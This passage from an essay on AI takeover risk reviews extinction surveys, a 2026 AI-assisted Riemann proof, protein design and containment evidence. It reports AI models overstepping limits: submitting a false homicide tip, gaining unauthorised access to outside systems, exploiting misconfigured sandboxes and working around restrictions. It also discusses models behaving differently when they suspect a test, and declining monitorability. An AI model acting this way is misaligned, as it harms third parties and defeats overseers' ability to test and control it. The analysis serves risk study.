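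In autumn 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several colleagues ran a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, the median estimate was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. That one asked only about such outcomes resulting from people's inability to control AI, which can't be more likely than AI causing them in any way. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual had to be inconsistent, but the result suggests that the answers were rough impressions.

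Both exercises predate the AI systems of 2026. More recent figures are mostly higher, but they come from small groups or individuals, many of whom have devoted their careers to the danger. The table gives the outcome each person or group had in mind.

| Source of estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders and thinkers on existential risk and AI safety, surveyed in February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% (median) |
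| Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Extinction caused by AI | 10% to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom", which has no fixed definition | 99.99% |

The February survey asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment together. The median answer was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. These figures don't show how likely respondents thought extinction alone was. One respondent put it below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and another thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about. Hinton, who has given such estimates himself, told CNN that people who do so are "really just making a wild guess", Axios reports.

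None of these figures separately estimates the chance that people would lose an open conflict. A forecast of extinction combines the chances that someone builds a superintelligence, that it is hostile and attacks, that it wins, and that everyone then dies. It may also include deaths from human misuse of AI, or a takeover without open fighting.

Suppose one forecaster sees a 10% chance that a hostile superintelligence will attack and a 90% chance that it would win if it did. Another sees a 90% chance of an attack and a 10% chance that the AI would win. If both put the chance of extinction after an AI victory at 50%, both will report a 4.5% risk of extinction, although the first thinks people would very likely lose the fight and the second thinks they would very likely win. To tell these views apart, researchers would have to ask forecasters to assume that the attack had begun. They would also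 have to specify how far ahead the AI was and whether it still needed people to keep its power on, since either could change the answers completely.

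## What present AI systems show

Nobody has yet observed an AI both far more capable than people and hostile to them. The systems of 2026 are better than any person at some kinds of work and clumsy at others, and they have done little harm without being instructed to. Their record is still evidence about how quickly an AI could surpass its opponents, how easily it could turn ideas into physical things, and how well people can confine it or judge its intentions.

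### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it working with Claude, the company's AI. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

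Yudkowsky and Soares chose this same feat to show how capable Sable, the takeover AI in their 2025 book, had become by the end of its training. The real proof came about fourteen months after the book, and no takeover followed. This is only mildly reassuring, because Sable wins through hidden aims and careless developers as well as great ability. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Claude has so far matched Sable only in mathematics. Still, the episode is evidence against treating any single intellectual feat as the point at which people lose control.

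For defenders, the speed of the advance matters more than the theorem. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) describes an earlier attempt by an unreleased research version of Claude, which failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a long-standing result on a related problem. The hypothesis predicts where a certain function equals zero, and the new result raised the share of those zeros that mathematicians can prove are in the predicted place. Scientific American wrote that the main problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Alpöge had the full proof by the night of 15 November, fourteen weeks after Anthropic's post.

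The magazine's judgement was reasonable when it appeared. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, thought the August result seemed to contain a real new idea, but even he was praising progress on the smaller problem. Still, a government that planned its defences around AI's limits in August would have had to revise the plan before winter. It would also have been working from old information, because the August result came from a model that Anthropic had not released.

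Mathematics suits AI in much the same way as Go does. A computer can tell whether a proof is correct, so an AI can try an enormous number of ideas in private and discard the failures with little loss. Alpöge said his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages. An AI planning an attack on humanity would have no such way to check its ideas. Mathematics also involves almost none of the waiting in Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping-trip example, so one would expect an AI to pull ahead of people there first. Its lead in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how large its lead is in strategy, persuasion or engineering.

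The proof is also somewhat encouraging for the defence, because it shows that people can rely on an AI's work without understanding it or trusting the AI, as long as a much simpler program can check the result. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told Associated Press that he did not yet understand the proof, but that the computer is "way pickier than I am". Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, expects that really understanding it will be a long and difficult process. People would need this kind of checking if they wanted AIs to write software with a proof that it works as intended. A year earlier, it was far from obvious that machines could check an argument this large.

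Proof checking still depends on somebody correctly stating what the software is supposed to do, and a proof about a program doesn't cover what people do, such as a guard opening a door. A proof checker couldn't assess most decisions in a war.

### From a design to a working object

An AI that attacked openly would have to make or control physical things, and the evidence on this from 2026 is more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes general-purpose models designing new proteins to bind to particular target molecules. Specialised biology models usually do this work, and they still helped here by supplying sequences and choosing candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*.

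A success rate of one in nine is much less of an obstacle if a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, testing 26 gives a 95% chance of at least one success. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a clever designer can replace a slow series of careful experiments with one large batch of rough ones.

The sum looks different for a machine with many new parts. Suppose a device needs ten, each with an 11% chance of working as designed:

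- If the AI builds the whole device without testing anything, the chance that all ten parts work is 0.11^10, or about one in four billion.
- If it first tests 26 versions of each part in a single batch of 260, the chance that it finds a working version of all ten is about 61%, and it can repeat the test for any part that failed.

So an AI at this level would still need laboratory tests, though it might need only a few rounds. It would need more if the design of one part depended on how another had turned out, and each round would take time. A protein that binds to its target may still do nothing useful, and a device can fail because of how its parts interact.

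Until it had enough robots, the AI would also need people to do the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks.

This fits Lee's point about unwritten knowledge, and it would probably have seriously constrained an AI that depended on untrained helpers in 2025.

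However, the trial tested mid-2025 models advising people, which is very different from a superhuman agent directing them. Those models were well over a year old by the end of 2026. An AI with money or stolen credentials would also have little reason to use novices when it could hire trained technicians who thought they were working for an ordinary company. And a result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a real effect. If a trial of this size had two equal groups and half of the unaided group succeeded, a rise to 60% in the aided group would usually not be significant.

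The protein designs and the laboratory trial suggest that AI is improving faster at designing things than at getting them made. If that continued, a hostile AI could for some time have excellent designs but no equipment of its own to build them.

### Keeping AI within its limits

Most of the recent evidence about confinement comes from developers' own tests, some of which went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies, during tests and everyday work at the company. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact.

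On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up tip. Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or enter personal data, among other things, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

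The Philadelphia police website marked the false homicide tip from Anthropic's Claude as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* dates that disclosure to 7 October, which was 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police put the delay in detecting and reporting the incident at two months and called it "unacceptable".

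Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of such tests and found three of the incidents. The search missed a group of records, and the company did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August.

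It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Four in 481 million isn't a rate of misconduct, because most of the records came from work that gave the model no opportunity for it.

These delays are more relevant to covert preparation than to open attack, which people would notice in less than 81 days. But an AI preparing to attack openly would benefit from every week its actions went unnoticed, and after the attack began, defenders would need to know where else it had been. Anthropic took months even though it had records to search, and an AI running on stolen computers would leave its developer no such records.

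Containment failures so far have mostly depended on openings that people left. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's search through recent tests of its unreleased models. In tests run inside the company's own sandbox tooling, which isolates a program from everything outside, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something it was not supposed to. Models made use of several sandboxes that people had set up wrongly, but did not compromise any outside system.

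This is encouraging about well-built barriers but discouraging about whether people will build them well. A hostile AI would look for a badly configured sandbox among the many that large companies run. Anthropic has since added a program that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model seems to be trying to escape or has unexpectedly gained internet access. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

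Models also differ in how often they exploit weak containment. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covered Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November. When Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, the model went outside the sandbox's limits in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

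Because the sandbox was deliberately weak, these percentages show how often a model took an opening, not how often it could escape a properly built sandbox. The fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests that a developer can change this behaviour a good deal within a few months. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the models became better at finding security flaws over the same period. So Mythos 5.2 was more able to get past a barrier but less inclined to try. The open attack scenario assumes that the AI is already inclined to try, so only the improvement in ability matters there.

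Even at a rate of 3.1%, if a hundred copies of an AI each met one such opening and acted independently, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of them used it. Copies of the same model probably don't act independently, and real openings may be rarer or harder to use than the ones in the test. But a developer trying to contain a dangerous AI has to care more about the worst copy than the average one.

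Nothing in these incidents suggests that the models were trying to harm people. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI has had similar trouble, and in September it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis would predict something like this, because getting past obstacles helps with almost any goal. However, the goals in these cases were short, fairly dull tasks set by testers. An AI that works around a paywall to finish an assignment may have no further goal once the assignment is over.

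### What good behaviour in a test proves

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests AI models before release. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that is hiding its aims would behave well whenever it suspected a test, so its good test results would reveal very little.

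A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hostile and hiding it. Suppose also that a harmless model passes every test and a hostile one fails half of the tests it does not suspect. A hostile model that never suspects a test would then fail 50% of them, while one that suspects 96% of tests and always behaves well when it does would fail only 2%. The table shows the remaining chance that the model is hostile after it has passed a number of independent tests in each case.

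| Tests passed in a row | Chance that it is hostile, if hostile models never suspect a test | Chance that it is hostile, if they suspect 96% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 8.3% |
| 50 | practically zero | 3.9% |

Ten tests that would have settled the matter for an unsuspecting model leave the developer almost as worried as before.

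The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because a model can consider that something might be a test without concluding that it is one, and might then behave exactly as it would have anyway. Anthropic tells its models that they may point out a suspected test but should behave as if the consequences could be real.

It also matters how often a model suspects it is being tested during ordinary use. If it did so 96% of the time there as well, its suspicion would not help it tell tests from ordinary use. A hostile AI would then have to behave well nearly everywhere or risk attacking during a test, and either would help the defenders. The danger comes from an AI that can tell the difference, and measuring suspicion only during tests cannot show whether a model can.

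Other measurements differ because they count different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic measured whether this suspicion had influenced the model's actions. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the suspicion had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

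cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. That is a serious gap, because a suspected test can also make a model behave worse. In July, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and the usual safeguards turned off. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes. A model that thinks nobody in its surroundings is real may see no reason to hold back.

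*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that belief excuses the model. The researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and studied how Mythos 5 reasoned about it. The model often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

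These findings make it hard to accept "it thought it was a game" as a complete explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour, however, gives developers little reassurance unless they can tell that the model did not suspect a test. Tools that read internal states could help with that, if they work on a model that has reason to mislead developers.

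Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and widespread misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Among the limitations it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe caused by misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one caused by widespread misalignment it has missed, as with the hostile AI in this scenario.

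If tests before release can't settle the question, developers have to watch their models in use. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for gradual release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether a system may continue to run. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI doing something it shouldn't are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers often use one advanced AI to watch another, and that they cannot yet guarantee that either will always behave as intended.

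### Beyond the reach of present tests

The broadest official judgement is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The report is the best single summary of expert opinion at the time, and no incident since then has come close to contradicting it. But it appeared nine months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and before UK AISI tested Mythos 5. After the summer of 2026, its ten-month-old findings on what AI can't do should not be treated as current.

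A hostile superintelligence would probably have near equals if it appeared when leading AIs were as closely matched as the mathematical results suggest. In September, two months before the Riemann proof, OpenAI said that its technology had been key to a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Two companies therefore had AIs working at roughly the same level in mathematics that autumn. Those near equals might not side with humanity, and Vaid's finding that agents copy one another's cheating is a reason not to assume they would.

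Defenders' ability to cut an AI off in time is almost untested. In the incidents that Anthropic and UK AISI describe, the models ran in their testers' own environments, and the testers could end the task. Nobody has had to remove a capable AI from thousands of other people's computers while it resisted. The incidents do show that noticing something is wrong, the first step in the response, can take months when the people in charge aren't looking for it.

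Present systems provide the least evidence about whether an AI would gain more by attacking than by hiding or making a deal. Today's AIs would have almost no chance of winning a fight with humanity, so by Saklakov's calculation even a hostile one should keep obeying, as a harmless one would.
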